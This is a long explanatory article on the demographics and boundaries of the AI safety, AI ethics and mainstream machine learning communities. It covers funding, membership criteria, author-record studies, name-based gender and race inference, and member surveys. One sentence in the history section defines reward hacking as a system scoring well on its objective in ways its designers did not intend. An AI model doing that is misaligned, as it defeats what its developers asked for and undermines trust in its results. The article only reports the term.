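# Who works in AI safety, AI ethics and mainstream machine learning, and how the differences feed the safety–ethics divide

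## The three communities and who counts as a member

AI safety, AI ethics and mainstream machine learning are three overlapping communities in artificial intelligence. People in AI safety do research and policy work on preventing accidents, loss of control and catastrophe from advanced AI. People in AI ethics do research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use. Mainstream machine learning is a much larger community of researchers who develop methods for computers to learn from data, mostly to make systems more capable.

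Safety and ethics researchers both warn that AI can hurt people, yet they seldom write papers together, and some of them attack each other's work in public. This separation is the safety–ethics divide. One explanation is that the two fields differ in the gender, race, training, country and politics of the people they attract. Testing this explanation requires deciding who belongs to each field, which is difficult because the usual criteria can place the same person in safety, ethics or mainstream machine learning, depending on which criterion is used.

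### Origins, venues and money

Mainstream machine learning grew out of computer science and statistics. Its main general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which together accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. Universities, public science agencies and technology companies pay for most of the work. The typical paper tests whether a new method does better than the old one on a measured task.

AI ethics came from older scholarship on technology and society. It gained momentum when AI systems in real use began to do visible, documented harm, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). In a well-known 2018 case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender-classification software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, began that year. Researchers in the field tend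 to ask whose values and interests an AI system serves, and they look for remedies in law, institutions and the participation of affected people as well as in code.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They treated very capable AI, which did not yet exist, as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought the concern to more AI researchers, and in 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned it into an engineering agenda. Two of the paper's five problems were reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want, and scalable oversight, where people must supervise work they cannot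 fully check.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, supplied many of AI safety's recruits and much of its money. The rationalist community, a neighbouring network around the web forum LessWrong, also supplied many recruits. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, describes a dynamic but insular community that developed mainly outside universities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which aims to reform the field's research standards from within, gives much the same account, citing an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that reports close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

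AI safety still has no conference of its own, whereas AI ethics has FAccT. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) found only safety workshops and panels at the big machine learning meetings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. New safety work often appears first as a preprint or a blog post.

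The funders differ too. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz co-founded, is the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The closest counterpart on the ethics side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) pledges the $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on labour, democracy, education, the arts and security. Only part of that work is AI ethics research. These figures cover only philanthropy, not university salaries or company budgets.

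*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) still treated safety and ethics as one community, listing the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety centre that opened in 2016, alongside the AI Now Institute, which opened in 2017 and studies AI's social effects. The two camps split openly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors answered that the letter overlooked harms already under way. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, wrote in *Time* that the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre, according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). Within weeks the Washington Post published a reader's guide to the factions, *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023).

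### Three tests of membership

People who count the members of these communities classify each person by some mix of the topic of their papers, who employs or funds them, and which community they say they belong to when asked.

The same researcher can count as a member of all three communities, depending on the criterion. For example, a computer scientist at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, might publish at FAccT on bias in hiring software and call herself a machine learning researcher. She would belong to AI ethics by topic, to mainstream machine learning by her own account, and to AI safety by employer. Her employer counts as AI safety because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a staff count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the Leverhulme Centre as a safety organisation with 25 full-time staff.

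The example is invented, but this problem does occur. A member of the centre's staff commented under the post that perhaps a quarter of those 25 do work relevant to governing very advanced AI, and the author offered to lower the figure. The same list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 staff each, which are both better known for work on AI's present social effects.

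Sorting researchers by topic depends on how the topic is defined, so this test is less objective than it looks. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and had to write one before it could count anything. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On that definition, research on bias, privacy and misinformation is safety research, and the imaginary computer scientist is a safety researcher after all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many people in the field would agree with this definition if asked, but argue that in practice the same people often reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone*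 (2025) warns that this narrower usage may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently.

The boundary of AI safety also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and concludes that it stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. A researcher who worked on RLHF throughout could therefore have stopped counting as a member of the AI safety community while doing the same work.

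Roytburg and Miller found that a topic test separates papers into safety and ethics more cleanly than it separates people. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the false matches, which left 6,442 papers. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches, so 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics and anything between is mixed. By this measure, 9.5% of papers were mixed, compared with 51% of authors with at least two papers.

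The 51% figure overstates how many people work on both subjects, because one stray ethics keyword in a single paper is enough to make a prolific safety author "mixed". Still, it is a reason not to sort individuals into two groups by their publications, although the two groups do keep apart in coauthorship.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, 1,770 in all. They had no safety conference to draw on, so they started with an existing collection of 383 safety papers and added 1,397 more from 35 mostly safety-focused organisations and a number of individual authors. Because they selected ethics papers by venue and most safety papers partly by employer, some of any contrast between the two sets will come from the selection method.

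Researchers can avoid these judgements by letting respondents classify themselves. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people and required only that they identify themselves as working on AI safety and ethics research. The researchers wanted to include independent researchers, governance practitioners who may not publish, and people who feel that narrower definitions of AI safety exclude them. However, this kind of survey only reaches people its organisers know how to find.

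### How many people, and which ones

The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. He used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and guessed what share of each one's staff worked on safety.

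Commenters pointed out errors in both directions. The Leverhulme figure was too high, while a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center's figure of 10 should be nearer 18 and that many Chinese groups were missing. He also objected that the post in effect counts people at safety organisations, and so misses academics who work on safety full time without using the label. The author agreed, and gave the example of someone who calls himself an "LLM researcher", splits his time between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarking, and would not be counted.

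Other definitions give different sizes, and the figures measure different things. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, puts the number of people working on the most important challenges from AI at a few thousand. Using keywords, Roytburg and Miller identify 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety, 7,264 who wrote only on ethics and 3,792 who wrote on both, though most of them appear on only one paper. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

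The most informative count of who does safety research comes from a conference-paper tracker that went online in 2026. Its makers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's total, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. Much of the rise is recent, as the share was 1.5% in 2023.

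The 8.3% figure depends on the instructions given to the model, which the researchers revised until the sorting fitted their own criteria, and they concede that the borders with neighbouring classes are fuzzy. About four in ten of the safety papers are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool it), which people study for many reasons besides fear of catastrophe. The trend is more reliable than the level, because a classifier that labels somewhat too many papers as safety would do so every year, and could hardly produce a 25-fold increase by itself.

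The makers then searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. For 2026, they found ties in about 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve, or 16%. For 2019, they found ties in 5 of 9, but nine papers are too few for a useful comparison. The period from 2019 to 2025 is a better baseline, and its totals imply that roughly a third of papers had a tie.

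The 16% is a lower bound because the search covered only the organisations on the list, the affiliations on a paper's first page and the opening part of the acknowledgements. The makers think they missed about a tenth of organisational affiliations. Correcting for that would barely change the result, though including organisations absent from the list could change it more.

Even so, this matters a good deal for the evidence on who safety researchers are. Most surveys of the field recruit through EA and rationalist forums, so they reach the people around the organisations and funders on that list. Those people are publishing more than ever, but their share of safety papers at the main conferences is shrinking. A forum survey may therefore describe the staff of safety nonprofits quite well but the people who write safety papers badly. This inference is uncertain, because a doctoral student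 with no tie to any listed organisation may still read LessWrong every day and see the surveys there. Counting conference papers also leaves out the reports, preprints and blog posts in which much of the older community does its work.

Newcomers also make the AI safety community harder to describe. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than the field's total staff in 2025. Even a two-year-old survey may describe a rather different group from today's members.

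Many people fit neither "safety" nor "ethics". Bo and colleagues found the two labels too narrow for their respondents and instead sorted them by kind of work into 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance and 10 normative. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the two fields together, so their sample probably leans towards people comfortable with both. A count based on machine learning papers can easily miss the lawyers, philosophers and policy staff among these respondents, and a count based on safety organisations will miss most of those who work at universities.

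## Author records: gender, race, field and country

Published papers list their authors and usually their institutions, so researchers can use them to compare the people behind two sets of papers. This avoids the main weakness of surveys, which is that many people don't answer them. But papers don't list an author's gender or race, so researchers have to infer these from the name or look the author up.

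Two studies of author records compare AI ethics with the rest of the field. One covers the FAccT and AIES conferences, and the other covers research on language. Neither covers AI safety.

### FAccT and AIES in their first three years

In *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, Acuna and Liang (2021) compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 from ten large computer science conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and the main conferences on computer vision and natural language processing. All the papers date from 2018 to 2020. Biased AI systems mostly harm groups that are already underrepresented in computer science, so Acuna and Liang wanted to know whether the same groups were underrepresented at the new ethics conferences.

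They took authors, institutions and citations from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. They estimated each author's gender and race from their name, using a model built on BERT, an early language model from Google. They defined each author's field as the most common subject of their publications over the previous ten years.

| | Ethics conferences | Computer science conferences |
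|---|---|---|
| Men (estimated) | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| White authors (estimated) | 52% | 37.2% |
| Black authors (estimated) | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Variety of fields (entropy) | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| Authorships from the US | 74% | 42% |
| Authorships from China | 8 in total | 19% |

The ethics conferences had more women and a wider range of fields, but their authors were also whiter and more American. The difference in Black authors was not statistically significant. Authors at the two kinds of conference were about equally senior, judging by their citations. Over the three years, the share of men fell at both, and the share of white authors rose at the ethics conferences.

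The 11-percentage-point gender gap is well outside sampling error. The gap in the share of white authors is less certain, because Acuna and Liang's standard errors imply a range of about 4 to 26 points. Neither calculation accounts for the model's errors.

The "variety of fields" row uses entropy, a measure of how evenly people are spread over categories. To calculate it, take the share p of authors in each category, work out −p × ln(p), and add up the results. For example:

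- If half the authors are in computer science and half in law, the entropy is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.69.
- If 90% are in computer science and 10% in law, it is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33.

Entropy is zero when everyone is in the same category. The ethics conferences' entropy of 1.88 is equivalent to having six or seven equally common fields, and the computer science conferences' 1.38 is equivalent to having four. This assumes natural logarithms, which fit the shares that Acuna and Liang published.

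Even so, about 70% of the people at the ethics conferences had computer science or AI as their main field, compared with 88% at the other conferences. Medicine, economics, psychology and sociology supplied about 1% each. The ethics conferences were no less corporate than the others. Google was the largest contributor to both kinds of conference, with 5% of authorships at the ethics ones and 3% at the others.

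The ethics conferences probably looked whiter than the computer science conferences largely because hardly anyone from East Asia published there. Institutions in China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan supplied about 25% of authorships at the computer science conferences, and the model would have classed very few of those authors as white. Without them, the white share at those conferences rises from 37% to about 50%, close to the 52% at the ethics conferences. This rough calculation can't show whether American ethics researchers are whiter than American machine learning researchers.

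### How name-based classification works and fails

Most name-based classification tools start from a reference list of people whose gender or race is on record, such as American baby names or the US census. For each name, the tool calculates what share of the people with that name belong to each group. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool assigns any new Leslie a 77% chance of being a woman. Many researchers then label every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for the other 23%.

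The method is popular because it is cheap and works at any scale, but it leaves some authors unclassified. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science*, a 2026 study of 6.5 million authors, could not assign a gender to 32% of them.

Lockhart and colleagues measured the errors of four gender tools and four race tools by surveying 19,924 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication and comparing their answers with the tools' output. The most popular gender tool was wrong for 4.6% of authors overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It was wrong for every non-binary author because it has no non-binary category.

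Chinese names were especially difficult for the tool, which mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. This is partly because writing a Chinese name in Latin letters removes information about gender. For example, a masculine Mandarin name and a feminine one both become "Zhang Wei".

Computer science conferences have far more Chinese authors than FAccT and AIES, so mislabelling Chinese women as men could have exaggerated the gender gap, but errors in the two directions may largely cancel out. If 22 of every 100 Chinese authors are women, then at the error rates above the tool would label 9 or 10 of those women as men and about 10 of the 78 men as women, so the total would hardly change. The undercount would be large only if women were much more common. If 40 in 100 were women, for example, the tool would count about 31. Acuna and Liang used a different model, which may have made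 different errors, but errors like these would not produce a gap of 11 points.

Race is harder to infer than gender, and error rates are highest for small groups. The best race tool that Lockhart and colleagues tested misclassified less than 10% of white and Asian authors, but its error rates for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors ranged from 55% to 80%. Black and white Americans share many surnames, a legacy of slavery, so a surname is often weak evidence of a person's race.

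The way researchers turn probabilities into counts also affects the results. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, studied the common practice of keeping only names that pass a threshold, such as 90% certainty. Washington passes because 92% of people with that surname in the US census are Black. People called Lee are 44% Asian, 37% white and 17% Black, so that name is dropped. Because few Black Americans have a surname as distinctive as Washington, a threshold undercounts Black authors and usually overcounts white ones.

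Kozlowski and colleagues recommend fractional counting instead, in which each author named Lee adds 0.44 to the Asian total, 0.37 to the white total and 0.17 to the Black total. This removes the bias caused by the threshold, but it still treats researchers as a random draw from the American population, and a Lee at NeurIPS is surely more likely to be Asian than a Lee in the census.

A model that infers race can give a plausible total for a small group even when many of the people it counts don't belong to that group. If 30 of 1,000 authors (3%) are Black, a model that misses 40% of them and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as Black will find 18 of the 30 and add about 19 of the other 970. Its estimate is therefore 3.7%, close to the true 3%, although about half of the people it labels Black are not.

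Such a model also understates real differences between conferences. If 6% of authors at a second conference were Black, the model would report 5.5%. The true share would be twice that of the first conference, but the model would show it as less than 50% higher.

These error rates are invented, but the shares are about the size of Acuna and Liang's 3.4% and 2.7%. Their failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that none existed. The overall level is at least believable. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that 2.4% of new AI PhDs who lived in the US were African American. That figure leaves out foreign students and researchers abroad, so it is only a loose check.

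Some researchers object to the method altogether. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) raise scientific and ethical problems with inferring personal characteristics from names. Three of them are trans and have names that the popular tools probably can't interpret. Lockhart and colleagues accept some uses but think researchers should sometimes refuse to make these inferences, and that estimates for whole groups are safer than labels for individuals.

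### Looking up language researchers one by one

For these reasons, Tint (2026) avoided using names in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, a study of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, for 15 keywords and took the 50 most relevant authors for each. Three fairness keywords ("bias", "fairness" and "ethics") produced 150 authors, and twelve other topics, such as machine translation and speech recognition, produced 600.

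Tint then looked up each author's profile, university page or personal website, and recorded gender from the pronouns there. Gender remained unknown for only one of the 750 authors. Tint also recorded the continent of each author's current institution, which may not be where the author grew up.

Women made up about 34% of the fairness authors and 18% of the others. Asian institutions employed 10% of the fairness authors and about 27% of the others. North America and Europe each had a larger share of the fairness authors than of the others.

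Two studies that used different methods on different groups of people both found more women and fewer researchers at Asian institutions in ethics. That agreement makes both findings much more credible than either study could alone. Tint's gender gap is also too large to be due to chance. If the authors were random samples, the true gap would probably be between about 9 and 25 points.

The samples aren't random, because the archive's search engine selected them using a ranking that favours authors who use a keyword often and recently. Tint reports that no author appeared under two keywords. This is surprising for words as closely related as "bias" and "fairness", and suggests that the ranking depends heavily on wording. "Bias" also has technical meanings in machine learning that are unrelated to discrimination.

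Individual topics also differ a lot from the averages. Women made up 40% of authors on question answering, the same as for "bias" and more than for "fairness" (30%) or "ethics" (34%), but only 8% of authors on speech recognition. Some of this variation is chance, because each keyword covers only 50 people, but it shows that women are also common in language research on topics other than fairness.

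In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) saw no systematic gender differences between subfields, but their method could easily have missed a gap like Tint's. They mapped 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024 by the similarity of their abstracts, coloured the map by the authors' inferred gender, and judged the result by eye. Their fairness category held only 133 papers, and they could infer gender for only 41.8% of first authors. At that rate, about 56 of the fairness papers would have a first author of known gender.

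### Why fairness research has more women

Part of the gender gap at FAccT and AIES could come from the mix of disciplines. Women are more common in many social sciences than in computer science, so a conference that admits sociologists will tend to have more women even if the share of women among its computer scientists is typical. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that women were the last authors, a position that often goes to the senior researcher, of 21.7% of papers at three language conferences, compared with 34.5% of papers in library and information science.

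Acuna and Liang's figures suggest that the mix of disciplines doesn't fully explain the higher share of women at the ethics conferences. About 70% of the people at those conferences came from computing. If 21% of them were women, as at the computer science conferences, then nearly 60% of everyone else would have to be women to bring the overall share to about 32%. That is possible for sociologists, since 56% of the American Sociological Association's members are women, but the others also included mathematicians and economists. So the computer scientists at the ethics conferences probably included more women than usual. Tint's results also suggest that discipline isn't the full explanation, since they come from within a single branch of computer science.

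Tint offers several explanations for the gap:

- **Self-selection.** People who have felt the effects of the field's lack of diversity may be more inclined to study fairness.
- **Role models.** Students may choose topics where they can see people like themselves, and professors may favour students who resemble them. Fairness groups may also be more welcoming. Each of these would attract more women to fairness, who would then attract others, while topics with few women would stay that way.
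- **Hiring.** Tint cites work by Ding and colleagues, who found that leading women in AI were more prominent at large technology companies than at universities. Other work that Tint cites found that papers with company sponsors were more likely to discuss possible harms. Together, these might mean that company jobs draw women towards fairness. Tint says this would need more direct research.
- **Language.** As few as seven languages have wide support in datasets and models. Researchers who work on other languages may find many mainstream tasks almost impossible, and turn to research on linguistic diversity instead.

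The self-selection and role-model explanations fit together well, because self-selection can explain why a gap began, while role models can explain only why it persists and grows. The hiring explanation is more speculative, because it joins two separate findings about companies and assumes that the same women account for both. One could test it by checking whether the women in Tint's fairness group work at companies more often than the women in the other group.

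The language explanation fits Tint's figures badly. If researchers turned to fairness because their languages were poorly supported, Asian institutions should have a larger share of fairness authors than of other authors. Instead, their share of fairness authors is less than half their share of other authors. Research on linguistic diversity may have fallen outside the three fairness keywords, but then it can't explain the gap between the groups either.

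A snapshot of authors also can't show whether women freely chose fairness research or left other topics because of how people treated them. Tint thinks both happened, and describes the gap as partly a failure and partly a success. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first papers onwards and see who changes topic.

### Which field is more diverse depends on the measure

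By Acuna and Liang's figures, the ethics conferences are more diverse in gender and academic background but less diverse in the countries represented.

*Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Freire, Porcaro and Gómez, 2021) calculates separate diversity indicators for authors, keynote speakers and organisers, then merges them into a single index for each conference. Such an index is useful for following one conference over time. But when one conference is more diverse on one characteristic and a second conference on another, their ranking depends on how much weight the index gives each characteristic, and choosing those weights is a value judgement.

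Whether fairness research is more geographically diverse than research on other topics depends on the measure. Tint argues that it is in one respect more diverse, because its authors came from five continents and the others from four. That difference comes from three fairness authors in Oceania. Entropy, which gives more weight to how evenly authors are spread across continents, reverses the order. Calculated from Tint's figures, it is 1.06 for fairness and 1.09 for the other topics, because the fairness authors are more concentrated in North America and Europe.

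Entropy also doesn't show which group is largest. A conference with 80% men has the same entropy as one with 80% women, although only the first continues a historical imbalance. So raw shares are usually more informative for gender and race, while entropy is more useful for fields and countries, which have too many categories to compare one at a time.

Readers also need some idea of what the right share would be. Most people in this debate accept equal numbers of men and women as the goal. Tint points out that there is no agreed target for geography, where the goal could be equal shares for each region, or shares proportional to population or to the number of universities.

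### Newer counts, and the missing one

Acuna and Liang's figures are now out of date. FAccT alone accepted 325 papers in 2026, nearly as many as the 381 they found for both ethics conferences over three years. No one appears to have repeated their count of gender and race since.

FAccT's account of its 2026 reviewing process (FAccT, 2026) divides the accepted papers by main focus, not by who wrote them. Evaluation was the largest category, with 115 papers, followed by people's experiences of and interactions with AI systems, with 78. Another 40 papers were about power and practice, and 30 were about law and policy. The conference therefore still covers a wide range of topics, but a paper's topic doesn't establish its author's field, since a computer scientist can write about power.

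The best recent series on gender in mainstream machine learning comes from ICLR. González-Márquez and Kobak estimate that women's share of first authors there rose from 11% in 2017 to 21% in 2024, and their share of last authors from 10% to 18%. These percentages exclude everyone whose gender the tool could not infer, including many people with non-Western names, which is a serious omission at a conference with so many Chinese authors.

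There is much better recent evidence on authors' countries. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias from 2015 to early 2026, including papers from FAccT. Authors in the US led 48.7% of them. In general fairness research, which supplies many of the definitions and methods used in the rest of the field, the US share was 58.3% and China's was 1.3%. An earlier review, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), found that most first authors worked in Europe, North America and other rich countries throughout the period it covered.

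Mainstream machine learning has moved in the opposite direction. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, found that China had become the conference's largest contributor. At ICLR 2026, China's share relative to the US depended on how credit was assigned, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). When every institution on a paper received full credit, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and the US had about 32%. When institutions shared the credit for each paper, mainland China had 28.1% and the US had 28.3%.

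China's share of general fairness research is tiny whether one counts all authors or only first authors, so changing the counting method could not close the gap there. Ethics and mainstream machine learning have therefore probably grown further apart since 2020 in which countries their authors come from, although these studies don't track the same conferences over time.

Chinese researchers do study bias. Shrestha and colleagues found that they led 17.2% of the papers on bias in language models and language processing, and 17.4% of those on bias in recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. They are scarce specifically in general fairness research. A count limited to FAccT and AIES would miss much of their work on bias, because Chinese authors have been rarest at those conferences.

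Nobody has published a count of AI safety authors by gender or race. The field has no conference to take authors from, but researchers could start from the safety papers that Roytburg and Miller collected. Looking up 400 of their authors at random, as Tint did for language researchers, would take a few weeks and give the share of women to within about five percentage points. For now, direct comparisons of safety and ethics on gender and race have to rely on surveys, in which people describe themselves but many of those invited don't reply.

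## Surveys of members: gender and race

Nobody has asked members of all three communities the same questions about gender and race. Each survey so far covers all or part of one community, and each team recruited respondents differently. Some of the apparent differences between the communities may therefore come from recruitment methods.

### AI safety: researchers and newcomers

The main gender figure for AI safety comes from AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In April 2024 the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 people active in effective altruism (EA). It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment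 research surveys* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers and by about 2 to 1 among the EA respondents.

The alignment survey was for technical researchers, but by the staff count described earlier, nearly half of the people in AI safety work on policy, governance or advocacy. That half probably has a higher share of women. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with AI safety mentors in each round, compared the research interests of 719 applicants who gave their gender. Interest in mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering models) leaned most towards men, and interest in AI governance leaned most towards women. If 10% of the roughly 600 technical staff and 30% of the roughly 500 others were women, women would make up 19% of the whole field. The 30% is invented, but it shows how far the ratio of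 9 to 1 could be from the ratio for AI safety as a whole.

Newcomers also include more women. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) covers four successive application rounds. Women's share of the applicants who gave a gender rose from 24% to 27%, then 29%, then 31% in summer 2026. Across all four rounds, 7.8% of the women and 8.2% of the men met the mentors' standard, so selection hardly changed the proportions. In 2026, 30 of the 107 applicants who met it (28%) were women.

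These figures come from application records, so they don't depend on people answering a survey. But they cover only the 1,373 people who completed an application and gave a gender, out of about 2,200 who applied in 2026. They also describe people trying to enter the field, many of whom will not stay.

In the winter of 2023–24, women were about 8% of MATS mentors and 20% of the fellows they supervised. A survey that reaches mostly senior people will therefore find a more male field than one that reaches mostly beginners, which matters for any argument about who answered AE Studio's survey.

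### The dispute over AE Studio's sample

A reader who had started the survey but not finished it challenged the results in the comments. He had found it long, and some of the compulsory questions didn't interest him. He also thought many researchers would hesitate to answer candidly, or at all, for a little-known company. He expected the respondents to value their time less and be less involved in the field. He guessed that they were fairly junior, often without a full-time job in alignment, and that the "leaders" among them ran small or informal organisations.

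AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing the work for more than a year. Some respondents named their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR. The survey took about 15 minutes, so a $40 donation worked out to $160 an hour. The company thought this was enough to attract busy people who give to charity anyway.

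The reply is fairly good evidence that the respondents were real alignment researchers, but not that they were typical. The list of employers includes any with at least one respondent, so there could have been a single person from OpenAI and dozens from training programmes. AE Studio posted an open link, so there is no response rate (the share of people invited who answered), and nobody can say how many researchers saw the survey and ignored it.

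The critic was probably right that the sample was young. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. But AI safety was growing fast, so a representative sample would also have contained many newcomers.

If the sample was too junior, the true gender ratio in 2024 was probably even more lopsided than 9 to 1, since women were more common among beginners than among mentors. AE Studio's data weakly support this. When MATS asked whether experience made a difference, the company split the sample at six months' experience and found a ratio nearer 5 to 1, apparently among the newest respondents. It found little change at higher cut-offs. The critic's objection is therefore a reason to distrust the exact figure, but not to think that the survey missed many women.

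A researcher who works on a much larger survey of EAs objected, in a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that AE Studio's results on which causes people favour didn't match his team's. But the two surveys roughly agree on gender. The larger one, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8% were men and 26.3% women, or 2.6 men for each woman. The ratio in the EA half of AE Studio's survey was 2 to 1, and the difference could easily be chance. This agreement is only mild support for AE Studio's way of recruiting, because both surveys were voluntary and the same kinds of people may have skipped both.

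### Is AI safety more male than mainstream machine learning?

The best survey to compare with AE Studio's is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), although it covers a different subject, whether AI systems could be conscious. It sampled at random from a list of people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two other large conferences or a leading journal. The invitations, emailed in May 2024, offered a $50 voucher and said only that the survey was about AI. Of the 9,407 people who received the email, 582 (6.2%) began the survey and 502 finished it. Of those who finished, 428 (85.3%) were men, 52 (10.4%) were women, three gave another gender and 19 preferred not to say.

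So both surveys found about 10% women. The margin of error depends on the number of respondents. For a share p among n people chosen at random, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In AE Studio's survey, where about 10% of the 125 respondents were women, the standard error is 0.027 and the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. In the other survey, which counted 52 women among 502 people, the interval runs from about 8% to 13%, entirely within the first. Comparing the two surveys could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6 percentage points, and the observed difference was less than one point.

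These surveys therefore don't show that AI safety is more male than mainstream machine learning. They also don't show that the two are equally male, because the formula assumes random samples. AE Studio's respondents selected themselves. Dreksler and colleagues invited people at random, which is much better, but about 94% of those invited never started the survey.

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues may have underrepresented women. Estimates based on names put women at about 21% of authors at large computer science conferences. If 20% of the people emailed were women, then 2.8% of the women and 5.7% of the men finished the survey, which is a large but plausible difference. Even if all 19 people who withheld their gender were women, women's share of respondents would rise only to 14%.

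A survey of language-processing researchers also found a much higher share of women. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) sought responses from the 6,323 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They advertised on the professional association's mailing list, on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, and with flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and also emailed 568 senior authors. The 327 qualifying respondents, about 5% of the target group, were 67% men and 25% women. This gender balance roughly matched that of attendees at the field's main conference in 2017.

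The 15-point gap between these two surveys of mainstream researchers is too big to be chance. Some of it may reflect a real difference, since language research draws on linguistics and other fields with more women. Differences in survey methods may account for the rest.

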